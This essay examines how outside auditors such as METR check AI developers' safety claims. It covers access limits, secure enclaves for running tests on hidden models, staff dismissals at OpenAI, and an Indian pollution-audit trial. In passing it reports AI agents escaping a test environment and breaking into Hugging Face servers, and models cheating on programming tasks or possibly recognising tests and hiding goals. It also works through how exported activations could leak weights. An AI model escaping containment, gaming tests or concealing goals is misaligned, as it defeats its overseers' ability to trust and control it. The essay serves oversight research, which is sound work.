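METR had two main objections to Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. It also had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. The main support for such a limit was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suggested that the follow-up may have pressured them.

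Anthropic revised this report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR published reviews of both versions. The later review drops two significant issues and six minor ones, and lists the dropped issues at the end. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This is sensible, because a company can use a reviewer's objections to improve its report without making the model any safer.

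A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but find the evidence for it weak. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found the evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A company could truthfully announce that METR shared its conclusion after such a review, and most readers would wrongly assume that METR had found the company's evidence adequate.

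### METR read about the interpretability work but did not repeat it

Interpretability was part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. One of the report's four general claims was that an alignment assessment, which included "interpretability investigations", had found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. METR agreed with this claim and rated the supporting information sufficient.

METR reached that rating by reading documents. The nonpublic evidence it lists is the unredacted report, the draft internal review and Anthropic's answers to its questions. Its public evidence includes the system card, some outside research, and METR's own tests of the model's behaviour, such as how often it cheats on programming tasks. METR lists no weights, activations or probes, and no means of steering the model. The word "interpretability" appears in the review only where METR restates Anthropic's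 claim. In the 2025 review, the closest METR came to raw evidence was sample data from alignment tests, and METR again reports no interpretability analysis of its own.

So METR could read Anthropic's account of its interpretability work and ask questions about it. Neither review reports that METR repeated any of the measurements, and the access the reviews describe would not have allowed it. With the same access, a reviewer of the Mythos Preview claim could ask which analyses Anthropic had left out, but could not recompute the 6.5% figure, measure the verbalizer's false alarms or try other steering directions.

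METR's ratings partly reflect this. METR agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it wrote "Uncertain" for the separate claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.

METR could point out this gap but not fill it. It recommended that Anthropic investigate how often evaluation awareness occurs in its tests and how it affects the results. Anthropic had already steered Opus 4.6 to suppress such awareness, but METR's review does not discuss that experiment. A reviewer with an interface for steering the model could have run its own version and reported the results.

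Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably did worse on it than the system card reported. The experiment measured a worrying ability, so a lower score was mildly reassuring. But the disclosure made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer who only reads documents will usually miss such problems unless the company volunteers them.

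After the 2025 review, METR said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its own current practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. For example, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown from one model to the next, which METR could not directly verify.

### How METR judged the redactions

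Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the 2025 report. METR judged them by four criteria, which it used again in 2026.

| Criterion | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: how much did the company remove, and of what kind? | Relatively little: details of data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote to mark it |
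| Justification: are the stated reasons accurate? | Yes: risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity | Mostly. One passage removed as "intellectual property" was only commercially sensitive, and a "public safety" label should also have mentioned operational security |
| Balance: do the company's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
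| Materiality: did the missing text bear on METR's disagreements or conclusions? | Yes, for the computation estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 | It had no large influence |

The computation estimates mattered to METR's conclusions, but METR could not check them. METR also agreed that Anthropic should withhold them, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement of unverified estimates. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic did add to the public report that it had shared an estimate.

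The criteria also apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, so they would not cover an analysis that researchers ran but never wrote up. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared in private correspondence, and no outsider can assess information that a company never shares.

METR tried to tell readers when private information had affected its conclusions. In the 2026 review, it labeled objections it had withdrawn for this reason "Issue resolved by private correspondence". Sometimes METR also disclosed the information. For example, it had wanted to know whether the model openly reasoned about cheating on a set of impossible tasks, and it reported Anthropic's reply that the model generally did. METR also wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. It withdrew that objection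 after Anthropic gave an explanation, but did not include the explanation in the review. Readers have to take METR's word for it, though they at least know from the label that they are doing so.

A reviewer can also add facts to the public record. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. METR learned and published that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human check of those tasks, which largely settled METR's concern.

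### Criticising a case and building one

In these reviews, Anthropic set out the evidence and arguments, and METR criticised them. METR distinguishes this from a holistic assessment, in which it would build its own case for how dangerous or safe a model is. A critic can find weak steps in an argument but is less likely to notice a danger the argument never mentions.

Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence, and classes METR's sabotage review as analysis. Buck suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts in a risk assessment and that the company should report the rest. Even if that is right, there is a good case for including interpretability readings in the outsiders' share, because so much depends on their error rates.

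According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, outside assessments can confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. METR's reviews are a form of confirmation that the Forum calls holistic review, in which the assessor checks the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

The Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from how it does work. Another form of confirmation is replication, in which the assessor reruns the developer's tests. The Forum says this often reveals mistakes in the original testing, or results that change with small variations in the prompt. But it adds that exact replication may be infeasible where it would expose sensitive techniques or intellectual property. Developers could easily apply this exception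 to interpretability.

The Forum also holds that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, and that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, the developer decides when an outsider looks and how closely. This is reasonable for giving the company good advice, but works less well for telling the public whether to believe the company.

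### The access terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR came closer to building its own case in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to specific nonpublic information, such as how the companies used these models. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, adds that METR reviewed nonpublic information about capabilities, alignment and control measures, and prepared a private report on each company.

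METR assessed each company's use of AI over a period, rather than a single model at its release. It thinks this approach is much more promising for assessing risks from misalignment, and could be repeated periodically. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, so a review at release may come late.

The public learns less about each company, however. Buck classifies the report as partly concealing which company a fact came from and deliberately making companies very hard to compare. He notes that comparisons give developers more to lose by sharing information, so making them difficult may have helped persuade four competitors to take part. But readers can't use the report to decide which company's safety claims deserve more trust.

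METR's summary of the terms does not mention activations or interpretability tools, so the wider access does not seem to have extended to checking interpretability claims. However, METR's *Updates* record that a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and that METR and Redwood Research later did similar work at OpenAI. Companies could presumably give outsiders similar access to their probes.

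### Who chose METR, and who could stop it

METR does not appear to have been lenient, and Anthropic kept working with it after the critical review of May 2026. METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting that October and November. But Anthropic decided each time whether to invite METR, and could have chosen a more lenient reviewer or none at all.

METR received no fee that could have influenced the result. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it does not need a developer's money. But it uses significant amounts of free model access from the companies, and its assessments depend on their cooperation.

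That dependence creates its own conflict of interest. A reader of Buck's essay compared it to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and, in the reader's telling, kept quiet because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but said Redwood was mostly free of it because Redwood does not rely much on official relationships with developers. METR relies on them more. If a company stopped cooperating, METR would lose the nonpublic evidence that makes its reviews valuable.

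The publication terms gave Anthropic further control. In 2025 METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review was for catching confidential information, not for approving METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. In 2026 Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. The only change was that METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6.

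METR was free to say throughout the 2026 process that a review was under way. This made Anthropic's veto over publication less dangerous, because people could have asked why if the review had never appeared. METR could also have indicated any redactions to its text. It wants future agreements to allow only redactions, with no general veto. Until then, the company can block a critical review.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) reproduces an internal rule that staff comments on developers outside official reports should rest on public information only. Under the policy, confirming that METR does not have access to something is also a possible slip, because it gives information away. These rules are reasonable for an organisation that holds several competitors' secrets. But if a company exaggerated its interpretability results in public, a METR employee who had read the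 private evidence could not simply correct it. Because staff may not be free to explain later, the published review needs to say exactly what METR saw.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer also depends on employees willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the dispute that followed was partly about communication with METR.

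In July, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR wanted independent investigators of such incidents to trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. But Redwood Research (2026), which took part in the investigation, says that the agreement with OpenAI limited it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with the attack.

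METR published its findings in late August, and the dismissals became public in early October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had disclosed.

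Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

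The public evidence does not settle who is right. The accounts are partly compatible, since someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still break a rule about what to share.

The effect on other employees may be much the same either way. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three researchers warned their dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on staff. An OpenAI engineer who knows that a published measurement is misleading now has to weigh the risk that telling an auditor will count as mishandling sensitive information, a risk the engineer can avoid by saying nothing.

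Reviews that depend on a company's documents and answers are especially vulnerable when employees are afraid to speak. METR's checklist for Anthropic worked partly because employees could read the company's answers and might object to a false one, and the interviews were a check on the same answers. Both safeguards require employees to speak freely, and for interpretability claims, the people who know about unreported analyses are mostly the researchers who ran them.

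The developer and the auditor would need to agree on rules for a protected channel before the review starts. Their contract could name the subjects staff may discuss, allow conversations without a manager present, and forbid retaliation for anything said within those limits. If the company believed an employee had gone too far, somebody outside the employee's chain of command should decide whether they had. OpenAI has not said publicly what rules applied to conversations with METR, and Korbak's account suggests that at least one of the people responsible for those conversations did not know where the limits were.

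Companies have a legitimate interest in limiting what their staff share with auditors. METR uses codenames for unreleased models and restricts information about them to the researchers directly involved, so disclosure to METR is much less risky than disclosure to the press. But METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer can reasonably ask its staff to send weights or training secrets only through an approved system. It has a much weaker case for stopping them from telling an auditor that a measurement was wrong, or that the company left out other measurements it made.

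## Secure enclaves: running tests on a model without seeing its weights

To repeat Anthropic's interpretability measurements, METR would have had to run computations on the model. Developers have good reason not to send out copies. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives this as an example of accidental exposure.

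Auditors also need to keep their test prompts secret. If a developer sees the prompts, they may end up in the next model's training data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises a worse possibility, that the developer trains its model to behave safely only on those tasks. Auditors usually test closed models through the developer's own interface, where the developer can read the prompts.

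A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer could load the model's weights and the auditor could load the test, without either seeing what the other loaded. The enclave would release only the results they had agreed to release.

### How the test runs, step by step

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and an auditor could do this on a machine rented from a cloud company. The protection begins with secret numbers that the chip maker burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and signs messages with it. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

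When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. If the cloud company inspected the memory, it would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

Encrypted memory doesn't protect the weights if the program inside sends them to somebody, so both parties need to know what software is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the previous layer measures it by computing its hash. The chip then signs a report containing all the hashes, called an attestation. Each party sends a fresh random number with its request, which the report must include so that the cloud company can't replay an old report.

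A hash alone shows only that some fixed program is running. To find out which program, the auditor needs the source code and a reproducible build, a way of compiling the code that produces exactly the same file every time. The auditor can then compile the software and compare hashes. Auditors who lack the skills can ask someone they trust to do it, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substituted program.

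Both sides also have to approve the test code. Each can write its part using a mock version of the other's model or data, and the enclave runs nothing until both have agreed. The developer can black out any secret lines if the software confirms that they call only functions from an agreed list (adding two arrays of numbers, for example), none of which can send data out. The auditor can hide parts of its grading method in the same way.

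The two parties then send the weights and prompts to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed, and shuts down. The party that rented the machine can switch it off early but has no other special power over it.

### What both sides still have to trust

Trask and colleagues claim only that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, not that it removes the need for trust. An accident at the chip maker could also break it, for example if the secret numbers leaked or the maker mishandled the keys behind its certificates. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them. But every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to use those layers against one particular auditor.

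The rest of the software matters just as much, since a flaw in any layer could expose the data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several published kinds of attack on enclaves, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. It suggests running the same audit on chips from several makers. That would make a false result less likely, because readers could choose which maker's attestation to believe, but it would also put the secrets at greater risk, since one compromised chip could leak them.

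*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current AI chips with these protections would withstand an attack, and that secure evaluation may need new chips. In the paper's version of secure evaluation, the model stays with the developer, which seems sensible while the hardware is unproven. If the enclave failed, the auditor's test prompts would be exposed, but the auditor could replace them at some expense, and the weights would still be in the developer's building.

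### The trials of 2024 and 2026

In the first trial, in 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tested the procedure with public material. They used GPT-2, an old model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows from a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Preparing and approving the computation took about 27 minutes, while moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The trial did not try to hide the model's architecture.

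Isaac, Messing and Lum announced on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a secure enclave. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which were held in reserve and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

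AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them. Trask and colleagues do not report the scores or the number of prompts, so the public learned that the procedure could work but not how safely Gemini behaved.

Trask and colleagues report that the test also fell short of the full procedure in three ways. Outsiders could not inspect all the code because Google's software relied on some proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because the build uses private signing keys. Lastly, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

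Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. There is no sign that it looked at the prompts, but AVERI's assurance that it didn't depends partly on trusting Google, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. An auditor would be in a better position if the developer didn't run its own cloud.

Both trials tested outputs only. Nobody read activations, trained a probe or steered the model, so a test like AVERI's could not detect awareness that the model does not show in its outputs. Auditors checking interpretability claims need much deeper access to the model's internals, under the same secrecy.

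### The "glass-box" design

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave in which an auditor can order measurements of a model's internals but cannot take the weights away. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls this "de facto glass-box" evaluation.

The auditor works through a standard set of commands, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four things it would allow:

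- Capturing activations while the model processes a prompt.
- Steering the model.
- Analysing expert routing. Many large models consist partly of sub-networks called experts, and each word goes through only a few of them.
- Computing input gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change a chosen output.

In this design, everything the auditor wants to take out has to pass through a "governed egress pipeline", which restricts and monitors exports to limit how much of the model an auditor could extract.

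The design can be deployed in three ways, which distribute trust differently so that more developers will agree to take part. The 2024 trial's organisers say that the developer, the auditor or an outside cloud company could host an enclave. A developer that hosts it keeps the weights on its own premises, but could switch off an audit or try to attack the hardware in private. A neutral host would protect the auditor better, but the developer would have to send its encrypted weights off-site, and I expect most frontier developers would resist this at first.

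According to the paper, the hardware protection is ready for use, but the interface is a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested.

### What the vllm-lens trial measured

Pour Demain has since tried part of the idea. It ran vllm-lens, an open-source interpretability library from AISI, with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave on eight high-end processors. The published figures come from McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service Pour Demain used and so has an interest in showing that the method is practical. Alejandro Tlaie, who did the research at Pour Demain, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September 2026.

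McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33–38% to the running time. In their detailed results, the increase was 33.4% for GLM-5.1. The 38.3% figure seems to be for another model, which they do not name. The timings below are for that model.

| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
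| In slow mode, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| In slow mode, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

The slow mode explains most of the added time. A graphics processor takes its instructions from an ordinary processor and needs hundreds of them to produce one token (a word or part of a word). To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. But a replay skips the code that vllm-lens uses to copy out activations, so the library turns the recording off. The enclave encrypts the traffic between the two processors, which slightly delays each message, and slow mode requires far more messages.

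The percentages compare slow runs inside the enclave with slow runs outside it. Reading activations took about 3.5 times as long as normal service without an enclave and about 4.9 times as long with one, so an auditor who worked directly on the developer's machines would still face most of the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could use slow mode only for the layers under study.

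Even a fivefold slowdown is tolerable for an audit of a few thousand conversations. The trial provides less evidence about security. Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report any attempt to get secrets past them.

### Checking the Mythos Preview claim in an enclave

An auditor could carry out most of the steps for checking Anthropic's 6.5% figure in such an enclave. The attestation could include a hash of the weights, and the auditor could repeat the published measurement, try many random steering directions and use new prompts that Anthropic never sees. Keeping those prompts secret is the best reason to use an enclave, since an auditor working through Anthropic's ordinary systems would reveal them to the company.

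Memory would be a problem. The activation verbalizer is a trained copy of the model, so the enclave would have to hold something like two frontier models at once. The 2026 test of Gemini used a single graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues say larger models will need protected clusters of many machines.

Measuring the verbalizer's error rates is harder still, because it usually requires fine-tuning a model so that the auditor knows the right answers. The four functions that McCann-Sayles and Verma list do not include fine-tuning. Anthropic could train the model and load it into the enclave, but would then know what the auditor had planted.

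The approval process also suits planned work better than exploratory work. The two sides could approve a hundred steering runs as one program, but interpretability researchers often look at a result, change the probe and try again. If each change took 27 minutes to prepare and approve, as in the 2024 trial, fifty changes would take more than 22 hours, with both organisations present throughout. They could avoid this by approving a flexible set of commands in advance, as the glass-box design does, and then relying on the export limits to protect the model.

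### How much exported activations could reveal

An auditor could export thousands of activations in a file far too small to hold a copy of the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a trillion weights, that an activation at one layer is a list of 10,000 numbers, and that each weight or number takes up two bytes. One activation would take up 20 kilobytes, and exporting one for each of 2,700 turns, the number in Anthropic's programming control, would produce 54 megabytes. The weights would take up two terabytes, about 37,000 times as much.

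The auditor might still be able to work out a part of it. Some steps in a language model are linear, meaning that they multiply the incoming activation *a* by a fixed table of weights *W* to give an output *c* = *Wa*. Suppose the auditor exports the values before and after such a step for 10,000 suitably varied tokens, and arranges them as the columns of two tables, *A* and *C*. Then

C = WA, which gives W = CA⁻¹.

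Apart from rounding errors, the auditor now has all 100 million weights in that step. A single long document contains enough tokens for this. The same number of activations from only one side of the step would not be enough, so an export rule has to limit which values leave together as well as how many. Nicholas Carlini and others have already stolen part of a language model that was in commercial use, in work cited by Hurel and colleagues.

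Exporting only a probe's readings is much safer, but it needs limits too. Anyone who knows a probe's reading *p* exactly can work back to the weighted sum of activations behind it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·a + b.

An auditor who can choose any *w* could set its first entry to 1, the others to 0, and *b* to 0. The reading then reveals the first number in the activation. With 10,000 such probes, one for each entry, the auditor could reconstruct the whole activation without formally exporting it.

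Rounding the enclave's output greatly reduces how much it can reveal. If the enclave releases only "yes" or "no" for each turn, 2,700 turns can reveal at most 2,700 bits, or about 340 bytes. If it releases only the number of "yes" answers, it reveals fewer than 12 bits. These limits hold even if the auditor's code is malicious. They would barely hinder an auditor checking the 6.5% figure, which is itself a share of turns.

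However, a limit on the volume of exports can't protect a trade secret that fits in two bytes. The length of one exported activation reveals the model's width, and routing data could reveal the number of experts. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. The developer therefore has to review what each output reveals before it leaves the enclave.

Strict limits on what may leave the enclave also make a surprising result harder to understand. Anthropic's probe and verbalizer agreed only weakly, and an auditor who wanted to know why would have to read examples. If the developer decides which examples may leave, it regains some of the control over the evidence that the audit was supposed to remove.

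### What a signed result leaves open

An attestation can show that a particular test ran on a particular model file, but not that customers use the same file. To connect the two, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the audit enclave publish a signed record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. The developer would then serve customers from enclaves as well, and each answer would come with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

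The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B and cost 2.2 times as much as running the same model on the same kind of processor without an enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version in a different setup. Compression also changes activations, so an auditor of an interpretability claim should insist on testing the exact version that customers use.

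The proposal works only if developers serve their models from enclaves. This is plausible, since Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for building such a service. Until developers serve their models this way, the auditor needs other evidence that the model in the enclave is the one on sale.

An enclave also cannot reveal tests that the developer ran elsewhere. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. An enclave could have produced a valid attestation for that version's score. A public register would help if it recorded every audit before anyone knew the result, but it would still miss the developer's internal experiments.

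Logs of those experiments are too sensitive for most developers to hand over. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* discusses replacing a human go-between with a trusted language model in a sealed environment. Such a model might read the logs and report to the auditor only whether the developer had left out any contrary results. Both sides would have to trust the model's judgement, though, and the developer would still decide which logs to give it.

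A secure enclave doesn't affect who chooses the auditor or the test. A developer could pick a lenient auditor, agree on easy prompts and receive a signed report that everything ran as planned. The developer and auditor also decide who receives the result, and if it goes only to the developer, the developer can withhold it.

### Supervised access and vetted staff

A simpler method is for vetted auditors to work on the developer's premises and computers, and leave without copies. The FRONTIER Act in the United States has rules for on-premises review. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), such arrangements are hard to scale partly because they typically need long legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits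 on the questions researchers may ask.

RUSI's report does not set out a procedure for supervised visits, but many of its recommended controls would suit one. These include security screening of staff, logs of each session, computers that do not allow exports, and credentials that expire automatically. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data and report any breach. The report draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and had Google's support. It adopts the three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which also argues that technical and organisational measures can probably control the risk of leaks.

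RUSI's ratings of the security risks of each type of access are discouraging for interpretability work. Access to read a model's internals carries a high risk of model theft and accidental exposure, and access to change them carries a high risk of manipulation and lasting unauthorised access. But RUSI groups reading activations with reading weights, and steering with fine-tuning. Someone who can read the weights can steal the model directly, while someone with a few activations usually can't. The effects of steering end with the run, whereas fine-tuning produces a changed model that can be saved. RUSI calls its ratings indicative, and a developer should not use them to refuse access to activations or steering without considering these differences.

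Auditors working on site can do things that an enclave does not allow, such as following up an odd result immediately, reading experiment logs and asking researchers why a measurement was left out of the final report. METR's three weeks of testing Anthropic's internal monitoring suggest that such visits are practical, at least for one trusted organisation.

During an auditor's visit, session logs and reviews of query patterns protect the developer from theft, but they also show the developer which tests the auditor ran. The auditor could save its most valuable prompts for an enclave and use the visit for logs and interviews, where secrecy matters less.

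RUSI makes screening reviewers a joint responsibility of developers and evaluators, which lets a developer reject a critical reviewer on security grounds that outsiders can't check. An independent body could screen reviewers instead, much as governments issue security clearances, and the developer would then have to accept anyone who passed.

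## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from Indian factories and company accounts

A developer that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one, and neither a secure enclave nor full access to the weights prevents this. AI audits are too new for us to know how much this matters. But companies in other industries have hired their own auditors for decades, and economists have tested an alternative in one of those industries.

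### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that look reasonable on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and each team had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

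Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $200–300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and only skimmed them. Industry sued to have the audits abolished because the regulator didn't follow up on them, but lost.

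Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test different rules at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
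- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared each of an auditor's readings with the re-check:

d = (auditor's reading − re-check) / standard deviation of the re-checks

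Dividing by the standard deviation made it possible to average pollutants measured in different units. An honest auditor's average should be near 0, and a negative average means the auditor made factories look cleaner than they were. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

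### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to re-check a sample of factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an important air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without looking too good. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

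Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than it was found in the re-checks. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Some auditors still lowered their readings slightly. For particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings under the new rules were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

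Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones, so any tendency of better auditors to volunteer for the better-paid scheme doesn't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL, the research centre with which the economists are affiliated, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference.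 Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate by almost half, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings are real.

The dirtiest factories probably responded because honest reports put them at the most risk of penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were below 1.5 times the limit.

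### What the trial can and cannot separate

The trial can't show which part of the reform was responsible, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes. There were too few factories to test each part separately.

When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers introduced it for everyone under the new rules at once, so another change at the start of that year could explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate at factories under the old rules when the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients.

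Duflo and colleagues offer persuasive reasoning, but no separate evidence, for random assignment and central payment. If a central pool pays but the factory chooses, the factory can still shop for a friendly auditor. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. Without re-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee and do no extra work. Re-checks alone would have to outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. The 80% figure is therefore not evidence for a scheme that adopts only part of the package.

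False reporting was common under the old system even though factories had to change audit firms after three years. The factory also chose the replacement, so the new firm had the same reason to be lenient.

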